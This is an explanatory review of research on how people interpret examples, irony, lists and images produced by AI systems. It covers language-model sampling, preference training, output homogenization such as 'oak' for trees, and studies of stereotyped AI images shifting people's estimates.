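The model accounts for the smaller N400 to an AI's implausible words, but low knowledge alone would not make the later P600 larger. Wu and Cai interpret a late rise in another experiment as an attempt to correct an error. If that applies here, readers may have been trying to correct the AI's implausible word, but this goes beyond Wu and Cai's equations. The equations also don't explain why people's brains responded so strongly to an AI's puns a second after the answer.

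Irony also fits the model awkwardly. Wu and Cai argue that when a speaker may not know better, an error explains a strange remark more easily than a hidden meaning does. But participants who chose "misunderstanding" blamed the AI for failing to take in a simple statement about fried chicken, not for lacking knowledge of nutrition. In the model, fidelity includes understanding what others say and is supposed to be high for an AI. Wu and Cai assume that a single fidelity covers both speaking and understanding, though they allow that people might expect a fluent machine to mishear.

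### Doubts about knowledge and doubts about intent

Rao and colleagues think people partly withhold the intentional stance from an AI. Wu and Cai think people doubt what an AI knows, though they consider the two explanations compatible. The counts of irony and misunderstanding can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose a speaker who has misunderstood always gives the compliment in earnest, and one who has understood gives it ironically 10% of the time. If the listener expects the speaker to misunderstand 2% of the time, the chance that the compliment is ironic is 0.98 × 0.1 ÷ (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02), or 83%, the same as the figure for the human speaker. The chance falls to the AI's 58% if the listener expects the AI to misunderstand nearly 7% of the time, or if the listener still expects 2% but thinks the AI uses irony a little under 3% of the time. Doubting the AI's understanding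 and doubting that it would make such a joke can therefore produce the same answers.

An experiment could separately vary people's beliefs about whether an AI understands the conversation and whether it means anything by its words. Wu and Cai propose describing a partner as an expert or a novice, which should mainly change how people respond to implausible content. For irony, researchers could also tell some participants that the AI's developers trained it to tease people, and others that they trained it to be literal. If people only doubt the AI's understanding, they should hear more irony once they trust it to follow the conversation. That trust should make little difference if they don't believe the AI means anything by its words.

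The pedagogical assumption requires the user to be confident in both the assistant's knowledge and its intent. In the mushroom problem, a user who was sure of both gave the narrow rule a probability of 0.9. If the user instead thinks there is an even chance that the assistant doesn't know the rule and named a mushroom from the basket at random, the probability falls to 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the user thinks the assistant knows the rule but picks at random from the mushrooms the rule covers. A researcher who saw only the user's conclusion could not tell which of these the user believed.

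Even if people don't attribute intentions to an AI when they interpret its irony, they may do so when it gives them an example. Irony and teaching both require a deliberate choice of words, but only teaching requires a wish to help. People may think of assistants as earnest products that developers have built to give straight answers, and so not expect sarcasm from them. This might also help explain why participants who considered AI more sincere had smaller brain responses to its irony, since they may have expected it to mean its compliments. If an assistant praised a user with this view for eating fried chicken all day, the user would assume it had misunderstood, but could still assume it had chosen its examples to help them learn.

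## How a language model comes to give one example and not another

Users may assume that an assistant chose its examples to help them learn. Whether they are correct depends on how the system arrives at an example. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may settle on an example by the same process that produces the words around it.

### From the next token to an example

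When a user asks for a mushroom that a warning covers, the model processes the whole conversation so far and calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until it draws a token that ends the answer. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. If "red" scores 2 points more than "brown" and no other word is in the running, the model writes "red" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

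*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible answers as a tree. Each token leads to a branch with its own continuations, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. An early word can therefore determine what kind of example follows. When Rios-Sialer asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was a woman by default. Even when the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the continuation sometimes still made the nurse female.

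A language model does draw at random, but from possible continuations of a text. The mushrooms in the basket affect the draw only through what the conversation and the training text contain about them. People don't write about things in proportion to how common they are, so even a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would not give a random sample of the world.

### What training rewards

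Training sets the scores in stages. Pretraining produces a "base" model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample replies so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Many also use preference training, in which people or other models compare replies and developers train the model to make the preferred kinds more likely.

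In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the assistant to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution to this problem is

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x) ÷ β)

where x is an answer, r(x) is its predicted rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three examples start out with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and raters give the first one point more than the others. With β at 0.5, the first example's probability rises to 83%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 97%. A mild preference can thus nearly eliminate two answers that raters considered almost as good.

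This formula is closely related to the one for a teacher, T(x | h) ∝ L(h | x)^α. The two would be identical, with α equal to 1 ÷ β, if all the examples started out equally likely and each one's rating were the logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true hypothesis after seeing it. Preference training would then produce the teacher that the pedagogical assumption describes.

In practice, raters generally judge whether a reply seems helpful, without testing what a learner would conclude from it. A rater who already knows that the warning covers the whole basket might prefer a vivid red mushroom as an example, although a brown one would teach the rule better. The predicted ratings also combine the judgments of many raters, so they reflect the current learner's needs only as far as the conversation reveals them. Because the old probability remains in the formula, an example that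 was already common in the training text keeps its advantage.

### A pull towards the ideal

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model's samples reflect both what is statistically likely and what counts as ideal. To separate the two, they invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−, and asked it to pick a sample number of hours. The hours averaged 45. Longer hours earned better grades in one version and worse grades in another, and in a control version the best grade went to 45. They ran each version 100 times, then repeated the experiment with hours that clustered around two values instead of one.

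| Which hours earned the best grades | Average the model reported | Average sample, one cluster | Average sample, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.9 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Short | 45.0 | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Close to 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The model reported the average correctly in every version, so the shift did not come from misreading the numbers. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed the grades or assigned them at random. Rewarding short hours moved the average sample by 8.5 hours, but rewarding long hours moved it by less than two, and the theory does not explain this difference.

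Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked the model for an average, an ideal and a sample value for familiar quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 quantities, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Since the averages also came from the model, this shows that its samples depart from its own estimates, which may be wrong.

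People's examples also seem to be pulled towards the ideal. In an earlier study by Bear and colleagues, which Sivaprasad and colleagues used for comparison, people put average television viewing at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63, and gave 2.87 as a sample. A human teacher's examples may therefore lean the same way, and learners might be used to allowing for it. But an early version of the paper by Sivaprasad and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the pull in people and in GPT-4 across such concepts. Someone who corrected a chatbot's example as they would a person's could easily correct it by the wrong amount, or in the wrong direction.

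Nobody seems to have repeated the glubbing experiment with current models, and later support for the theory is indirect. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with versions of the same models after fine-tuning and usually preference training. They measured how well each version's probabilities predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base version did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained versions usually did better in one-round games and choices between lotteries, where people's behaviour is closer to what theory recommends.

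Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of. Sivaprasad and colleagues similarly report that the pull towards the ideal was already present in pretrained models and grew stronger with preference training. But predicting somebody's next move in a game is a different task from picking an example, so the findings agree only on the general direction of the shift.

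### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model can describe how common things are and still not give examples in those proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

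Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some of the distributions, the best token's score was 14 points or more above the second best. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the first token about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Even at 2, the highest setting available, it is about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

Asking for many examples in one reply worked much better. On a measure that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, the lists were within 0.03 of the requested distributions, whereas single answers were off by 0.52. A user who asks for one example in each of ten new chats may therefore see less variety than one who asks for ten examples at once. The prompt had supplied the proportions for these lists, though, and recalling real-world proportions is harder. When GPT-4o described public opinion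 on 100 survey questions, it was off by 0.22, about half the error Jang and colleagues got when they had the model answer as one imagined respondent after another.

The same narrowing appears when nobody specifies a distribution. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. Oak made up 95% of the answers. In a study from around 2004, 31% of American students named oak first. Across 20 categories that both studies covered, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers.

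The comparison is rough, because the students were listing as many items as they could and came from a narrow group. Oaks also came first in 95% of replies without the one-word limit, so the limit doesn't explain the oak answers. The pattern reversed for countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers varied among places such as Japan, France and Canada.

The models were not just repeating the most common words, because their most popular answer was also the one used most often in general text, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. They may choose oak because it is a good example of a tree, as a robin is of a bird. A teacher might also choose oak for a child learning the word "tree", but would choose differently for a gardener who wanted to know how varied trees can be. Asking a model for variety doesn't necessarily produce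 much. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian made up 44% of the answers.

The narrowing begins before preference training. In the largest openly documented model that Parikh followed through its training, the share of answers matching the other models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% during fine-tuning on sample replies, then changed little. In a related model from an earlier generation, Jang and colleagues found that sampling got worse at every stage, including preference training. They also found the problem in a model that its developers say was fine-tuned without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two studies measured different things, so they don't settle how much each stage contributes, but a preference for helpful answers can't be the whole cause.

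Many current assistants write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, but the text can include several possible examples and compare them, which looks more like a teacher's choice. However, of the 25 models in which Parikh could switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional one-word answers with it on. This may be weak evidence about reasoning in a real lesson, because a bare request to name a tree gives the model no information about the learner.

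### What a default example is worth

A habit like the one for oaks can make an example almost useless as evidence about a rule. In the basket of four red and eight brown mushrooms, an assistant giving an example of the narrow rule must name a red one. So what the user should conclude from a red mushroom depends on how often the assistant would also name a red one when the rule covers the whole basket.

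| How the assistant picks when the rule covers every mushroom | Chance of a red one | Justified belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| As a helpful teacher, α = 1, one round | 1/9 | 0.90 |
| At random | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| By habit, as models name oaks | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The last figure is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95). The 95% comes from trees and is only an illustration, since no one has measured what models say about this basket. The calculation shows that a default can be a true, sensible and even typical example, and still give the user almost no evidence for the narrow rule. Someone who took it for a teacher's choice would be 90% sure of that rule, when the evidence justifies being only about 51% sure.

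### Whether a model can choose as a teacher would

Developers could try to close this gap by changing the machine. In *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) argue for machines that choose what to show people by considering what those people believe and want, as human teachers do. Even children teach this way. In one experiment the paper describes, a toy had 20 buttons, of which only three played music. Children showing the toy to somebody who knew nothing about it pressed all 20, because seeing only the working buttons might suggest that every button worked. Children pressed just those three when the other person already knew that only a few buttons worked.

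A system that teaches like this needs to estimate what the learner already thinks. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) built such a system, called ATOM. It infers from a student's guesses which misconception the student probably has, then picks the example that should do most to correct it. For instance, a student who answers 2/5 to 1/5 × 2/5 seems to be applying the rule for addition, so ATOM would show them a multiplication with equal denominators. They compared ATOM with GPT-4, which they told about the possible kinds of student and instructed to infer which kind it was teaching.

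With simulated students, GPT-4 adapted its examples to some extent but did substantially worse than ATOM. With human students, who had ten minutes to work out what a "mystery machine" did to numbers, GPT-4 and ATOM both did better than random selection of examples. This is the most direct evidence that a language model's examples can help people more than random ones. It doesn't show that an assistant picks examples this way when a user simply asks for one, because the prompt set out the teaching problem and the researchers corrected any wrong answers in GPT-4's examples. The study also used an early version of GPT-4, and today's models may well adapt better.

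In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested related skills in 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both as speakers and as judges of what others had said. One task used questions with a false assumption, like asking the age of the present king of France. A good speaker points out that there is no such king, and a good judge notices whether an answer has done so. Another task involved small choices of wording, such as "the sun" instead of "a sun".

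Sieker and Zarrieß found that many of the models were considerably better at judging answers than at producing them, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict producing a good answer to it. The gap was especially large on the test with false assumptions, but only three older models were given that test. The study measured whether language suited its context or followed logically from what came before, which is not quite the same as whether it told a listener what they needed. Still, a model that can recognize a helpful example won't necessarily give one. An assistant might improve on its first example by drafting several and judging them, but the study did not test this.

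VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested models as cooperative speakers more directly in *Flout at Your Own Risk*. In their game, three "directors" instruct a "builder" who is copying a block structure. Normally each director sees only one side of the structure, but in one version every player can see all three views. Games began with the structure about 30% complete on average. Two small OpenAI models, each working alone from the three views, reached 92% and 93%. When the same models had to work through directors' instructions, they reached only 40% and 46%.

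Communication evidently caused trouble even when nobody had private information. But the lone builder also received a list of three legal moves at each step, based on the correct structure, so poor instructions cannot have caused the whole drop. The builder may also have misunderstood some good instructions. The directors were addressing another model, which may need different help than a person would.

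These results give some support to Gweon and colleagues' proposal as a plan for building teachers. ATOM shows that the idea works when designers can list the mistakes a student might make, as in the fractions task, which had only nine candidate rules. Everyday conversation has no such list. An assistant can ask what the user already knows or infer it from earlier messages, but a user who types "give me an example" provides hardly anything to adapt to.

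### Firm beliefs from a knowledgeable source

In *How AI can distort human beliefs* (2023), Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued that people form firm beliefs from sources they take to be knowledgeable, and that this makes errors and biases in AI output particularly harmful. Their argument applies even if users don't think of the system as a teacher.

A user sees the token that the model drew, but not its probability. The word "red" looks the same on the screen whether it had a 55% chance or a 99% chance, unless the model also writes something about its uncertainty. A person who was only just inclined to say "red" might hesitate. If users take fluent wording as a sign of knowledge, they could become equally sure of the answer in either case.

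Whether people think chatbots are knowledgeable is less clear. The high ratings in the reference game were for ChatGPT's reasoning, not its knowledge. People's brains also responded more weakly to implausible statements when they came from an AI, which suggests that people expected it to get facts wrong.

People who used the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' study became slightly more confident. This fits the argument but doesn't confirm it, since examples that agreed with their guesses would have encouraged them regardless of the source. An experiment could vary how knowledgeable the source appeared, then measure how confident people became and how readily they changed their minds after a correction.

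## Whether people take AI-made examples and images as typical

If a chatbot names an oak nearly every time someone asks for a tree, its answers are a poor guide to how common oaks are. They mislead only users who make a typicality inference, meaning users who conclude that what they see in the output is common in the world. The experiments that come closest to testing this inference use pictures of people at work, because researchers can count the men and women in them and compare the totals with employment statistics.

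AI-made images of workers often differ greatly from workforce statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several generations of image generators on 20 occupations, with 100 images per occupation from each generator. In every generator, at least 97% of the programmers and 96% of the engineers looked male, and the gap between the images and the US workforce was still large in the newer ones.

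### Picking out the financial manager

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether such pictures change people's judgements. In one experiment, 100 people each saw 100 screens showing six faces: a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. On each screen, they clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager.

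Half of them then looked at pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The researchers had asked it for headshots without mentioning race or gender, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. Participants knew an AI had made the pictures, which they saw three at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times. The other half looked at abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then repeated the first task. The table shows the percentage of clicks on each kind of person.

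| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Clicks on White men rose by 5.8 percentage points after the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 points after the fractals. The seven-point difference is a little under half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

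The comparison with fractals shows that the change did not come from doing the task twice. But nobody saw pictures of a balanced set of managers, or the same pictures credited to a photographer. The pictures changed people's choices, and they might have done so regardless of where people thought they came from.

The clicks also don't measure how common participants thought White male managers were. Someone who thought White men held a third of the jobs, more than any other group, would have good reason to click on the White man every time. Participants spread their clicks across groups, so they must also have been responding to something else, such as how individual faces looked.

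Even if the clicks did match people's estimates, the change was much smaller than a fair sample would justify. Suppose someone starts at 32% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had met ten financial managers. If they treated the 100 pictures as 100 more managers, they would end up at about 80%. To move only to 38%, they would need to hold their original belief as firmly as if they had met about 800. The average change could also come from a few people who treated the pictures as a fair sample and many who ignored them.

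### Six faces and a percentage

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked for estimates directly. In four experiments, US residents looked at six pictures and then answered a question about the real world:

- What percentage of chefs, dietitians or journalists in the US are White?
- What percentage of accountants, mathematicians or tailors in the US are men?
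- What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards?
- What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings?

Some participants saw a uniform set of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the generator. Everyone in the set was White, male, bearded or wearing a head covering, depending on the question. Others saw a mixed set from versions the researchers had adjusted to produce more variety. The researchers told some people in each group that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

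On all four questions, people who saw mixed pictures gave lower estimates than people who saw none. Uniform pictures raised the estimates on every question except the one about White chefs, dietitians and journalists. Thinking the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference.

This is the most direct evidence that people infer what is typical from AI-made pictures, because the questions asked how common something was. However, the procedure drew attention to the feature that the final question asked about. In the beard experiment, participants described each man's age, skin tone and facial hair before they estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards. After noting six beards in a row, they could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. People pay much less attention to such pictures in a slide show or an advertisement.

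AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people's estimates were too high to begin with. The mixed set for chefs showed one person from each of six racial groups, so anyone who took it as representative would conclude that about 17% of American chefs are White.

The sets were not always typical of the generator's output either. The six White chefs included three women, although women made up only 0.18% of the 10,000 chefs that Stable Diffusion XL produced for the same researchers. The all-male set of accountants was more typical, since men made up about 91% of the generator's accountants and a random six would all be men more than half the time. Viewers were told who had made the pictures, but the experiments did not vary what they were told about how each set of six was chosen.

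### Stereotyped pictures and implicit bias

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) found no such effect from stereotyped pictures, but they measured something different, the association between men and brilliance. They used an implicit association test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. People who link brilliance with men should sort faster when words like "genius" share a key with words like "he" than when they share one with words like "she". A positive score means a stronger link between brilliance and men.

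Before the test, participants tried out what they believed was a new image generator. They chose jobs from a menu and saw four pictures for each, all made in advance with Stable Diffusion XL. Six of the jobs were stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six were stereotypically female, such as nurse. A comparison group saw only pictures of objects, such as books and telephones.

In the first study, with 833 people, the comparison group scored 0.20 on average. The average was 0.18 when every picture matched the stereotype and 0.15 when three out of four did. Neither differs significantly from 0.20, and both are lower, whereas a harmful effect would raise the score. For the fully stereotyped pictures, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about a sixth of a standard deviation. Stereotyped pictures did not change people's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance either.

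Pictures that reversed the stereotypes, with female physicists and male nurses, lowered the score to 0.10. In the second study, people who had seen these pictures scored lower than people who had seen no pictures, but not significantly lower than people who had seen pictures of objects. The effect disappeared in the third study, so it is too unreliable to count as evidence that people learn from surprising pictures but not from familiar ones.

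These results are compatible with those of AlDahoul and colleagues, because a person can raise their estimate of how many physicists are men without coming to see men as more brilliant. For the pictures to affect the test, a viewer had to connect physicists with men and then physics with brilliance. Men and women also appeared equally often overall, because the female nurses and librarians balanced the male physicists and engineers. Sim and colleagues did not ask what percentage of physicists are men, the question most likely to show an effect.

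The studies also differed in how many pictures participants saw and how they were tested. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment saw 300 pictures of one job, counting repeats, and then answered the same question they had answered before seeing the pictures. Those in Sim and colleagues' study saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs and then took a test that did not mention jobs. The researchers suggest this exposure was too little to strengthen an association people had been learning all their lives.

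More exposure might matter, but the evidence is indirect. In the first two studies, people who said they used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views. The pictures may have caused this, or the people who use these tools most may have differed from the start. Sim and colleagues also cite an image-search experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in which people who saw stereotyped results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions. Perhaps people have more reason to treat search results than AI-made images as a sample of the world, since many search results are photographs of real people.

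### Three explanations for a shift in estimates

If someone sees six male accountants and then gives a higher estimate of how many accountants are men, there are at least three possible reasons.

The pictures may have made male accountants easier to think of. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and recent examples come to mind easily. This could happen even if the viewer had no beliefs about where the pictures came from.

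The viewer may instead treat the pictures as a random sample of accountants. Suppose they start out thinking that 60% of accountants are men, as firmly as if they had met ten accountants and six were men. Seeing pictures of six men would raise their estimate to 75% (12 out of 16), while seeing three men and three women would lower it to 56% (9 out of 16).

Or the viewer may think that the system chose the pictures as good examples of accountants, which is the explanation closest to the pedagogical assumption. If they also think that a good example shows the usual case, they will conclude that most accountants are men. But they could conclude this from one picture. A helpful illustrator would draw a man whether men made up 60% of accountants or 95%, so the viewer would learn very little from five more pictures of men.

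The table shows how each explanation would predict the shift to change if it were the only one at work.

| Change to the experiment | Male accountants come to mind easily | Viewers assume a random sample | Viewers assume good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six similar pictures instead of one | Larger shift | Larger shift | Little difference |
| Viewers learn that an editor picked the pictures as clear examples | Little difference | Smaller shift | Little difference |
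| Viewers learn that someone deliberately left out the women | Little difference | No shift | No shift |
| The question comes a week later | Smaller shift | Little difference | Little difference |

None of the experiments made these comparisons. Glickman and Sharot's result fits all three explanations, since people saw many similar pictures and answered right after. They say nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

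The comparison between an AI and an artist is slightly more informative. Most people would expect an artist to decide what to draw. If viewers thought the AI sampled from the world while the artist chose, the AI's pictures should have changed their estimates more. AlDahoul and colleagues found no sign of this, which fits the idea that the pictures simply came to mind when viewers made their estimates. But viewers may instead have assumed that both sources sampled at random, or that both chose good examples. The researchers also chose sample sizes to detect effects of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

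The mixed pictures are weak evidence that viewers did not treat the images as a teacher's choice. A teacher might show three male and three female accountants to show that accountants can be either, much as the teachers in the widget experiment picked a short, a medium and a long line. A viewer who read the set that way would have little reason to conclude that half of all accountants are women. Yet the mixed pictures did lower people's estimates, as we would expect if viewers took them as a random sample or just found female accountants easier to think of. The evidence is weak because a teacher's choice to include women could also suggest that female accountants are not rare.

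Sim and colleagues used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect ideas, to study the association between men and brilliance. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the pictures made male physicists come to mind more easily.

People's preferences are relevant to the random-sample explanation. In Sim and colleagues' third study, 44% of participants preferred image generators to show the real proportions of men and women in each job, 32% preferred equal numbers, and 4% preferred pictures that went against the stereotype. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* reports a similar preference in a US sample chosen to be representative in age, sex and ethnicity. People who want pictures to match reality may assume that they do, and would then be justified in learning proportions from them. Neither study measured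 that assumption, and someone could want accurate pictures because they think the current ones are inaccurate.

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's beliefs about the source did affect how often they changed their answers. Participants judged whether 12 faces were on average more sad or more happy, then saw another answer and could change their own. When an AI's answer disagreed with theirs, they changed their own 33% of the time if they knew it came from an AI, but only 17% of the time if they thought it came from another person. When the answer really came from a person, they changed their own 32% of the time if it was labeled as an AI's and 11% of the time if it was labeled as a person's.

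A difference between that task and looking at pictures could explain the contrast. An answer of "more sad" is a claim about the faces, so it makes sense to consider how good its source is at judging faces. But a viewer may absorb a picture of a male accountant without asking how reliable its source is, because the picture isn't a claim about accountants in general.

### Stories and invented people

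Nobody seems to have tested whether reading a language model's examples changes people's estimates of how common those things are. The only evidence of such changes comes from pictures.

The closest study of text appears to be *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write descriptions of characters, controlled how far these followed gender stereotypes, and studied people's first impressions in four experiments with a total of 782 participants. They conclude that AI text will amplify people's existing bias if developers do nothing to prevent it, and that safeguards can remove or even reverse the bias. But a first impression is a judgement about an individual, so a reader could form a stereotyped impression of one character without changing their mind about how common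 a trait is among men or women.

There is plenty of material for a direct test. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occurred in 88.3% of them. The words included the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara", the setting "lighthouse", and the jobs "clockmaker" and "librarian". These words are not common in published literature.

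Clockmakers would suit an experiment well because real ones are rare and few people have strong beliefs about how many there are, so even a modest change in estimates should be easy to detect. One group could read ten of these stories, another could read ten with the clockmaker changed to a bus driver, and both could then estimate how many people in a thousand have each job. Researchers could also compare the stories with case studies describing the same people. Readers don't usually expect jobs in fiction to reflect the labour market, so the stories may affect their estimates less. But if reading about clockmakers only makes them come to mind more easily, stories and case studies should have similar effects.

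Case studies and customer profiles are probably the more worrying kind of text, since people read them to find out what others are like. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that language models describe invented people more positively as they add more detail. The descriptions often contain words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community". A marketing team that took a hundred such profiles as a sample of its customers would overestimate how contented they are and how close they are to their families. The study examined only the profiles, not what readers concluded from them.

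### Learning about the model instead of the world

People can also treat a model's output as evidence about the model. If an image generator draws six male accountants, a viewer might decide that the generator is biased and not change their estimate of how many accountants are men. This would be the right response if they thought the generator drew men regardless of the real proportion.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one of a model's answers to its other abilities. They collected 18,972 judgements. For each one, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test questions, in subjects ranging from mathematics to law.

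Vafa and colleagues call the pattern of these revisions the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to x′. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, gives them no reason to change their estimate of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise them. Averaged over random pairs, this model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

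These generalizations can mislead. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but makes mistakes in basic calculus. The second model is better, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with basic calculus too. That user may end up with more wrong answers than a user of the weaker model, who never tries it on calculus.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely than not to be right, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. If users needed to be 99% sure because mistakes were serious, expectations matched GPT-4's performance worst, although the differences between models were small. Seeing a capable model answer one question correctly seems to make people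 too confident in its other answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers expect people's generalizations to change as they gain experience.

Participants in this study treated an answer as a sample of what the model can do. They might also have treated it as a sample of the world, but the researchers asked only about the model. AlDahoul and colleagues asked only about the world. A single experiment could show viewers the same six pictures and then ask both what percentage of real accountants are men and what percentage of the generator's next hundred accountants will be. Viewers who raised only their second estimate would have learned only about the generator. If both estimates rose, but a warning that the generator favours men lowered only the estimate for real accountants, viewers must have been taking its output as a guide to the world until they had a reason not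 to.

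## Whether people take an AI's list or answer as complete

An answer can mislead by leaving something out. A user who gets a list of five side effects from an assistant may infer that no others are worth knowing about. Psychologists have studied this inference with human teachers, often using toys with functions that aren't obvious.

### A toy with four functions

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. It had four functions that weren't obvious from looking at it: a tube that squeaked, a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror inside a pair of tubes. The experimenter introduced it in one of four ways:

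- She said she would show the child how her toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak again.
- She did the same, then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down.
- She said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and tried it again.
- She admired the toy without making it do anything.

She then told every child to play with the toy and see if they could figure out how it worked.

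| Introduction | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who received the full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also tried fewer things in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the lesson with the other introductions combined, not with each one separately. The playing times are the least convincing result, because children who saw the apparent accident played only 14 seconds longer than those who received the lesson.

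The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. Children in it heard the same words and saw the same demonstration as children in the full lesson, from an adult who seemed to know the toy equally well. But because she left early, they had reason to think she might have shown them more, and they found nearly twice as many of the toy's other functions.

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with the same reasoning that applied to the unmentioned brown mushrooms. A helpful teacher who knew of more functions would have shown them, but someone trying parts of the toy at random gives no evidence about the parts they didn't try.

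In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson meant for another child, but not after watching the experimenter teach an adult. The researchers attribute the difference to teachers choosing what to show based on what the learner already knows. Another child probably knows about as much as the listener, while an adult may not need to see everything. Similarly, chatbot users have less reason to infer anything from an omission if they think the answer was written for someone who knows more than they do.

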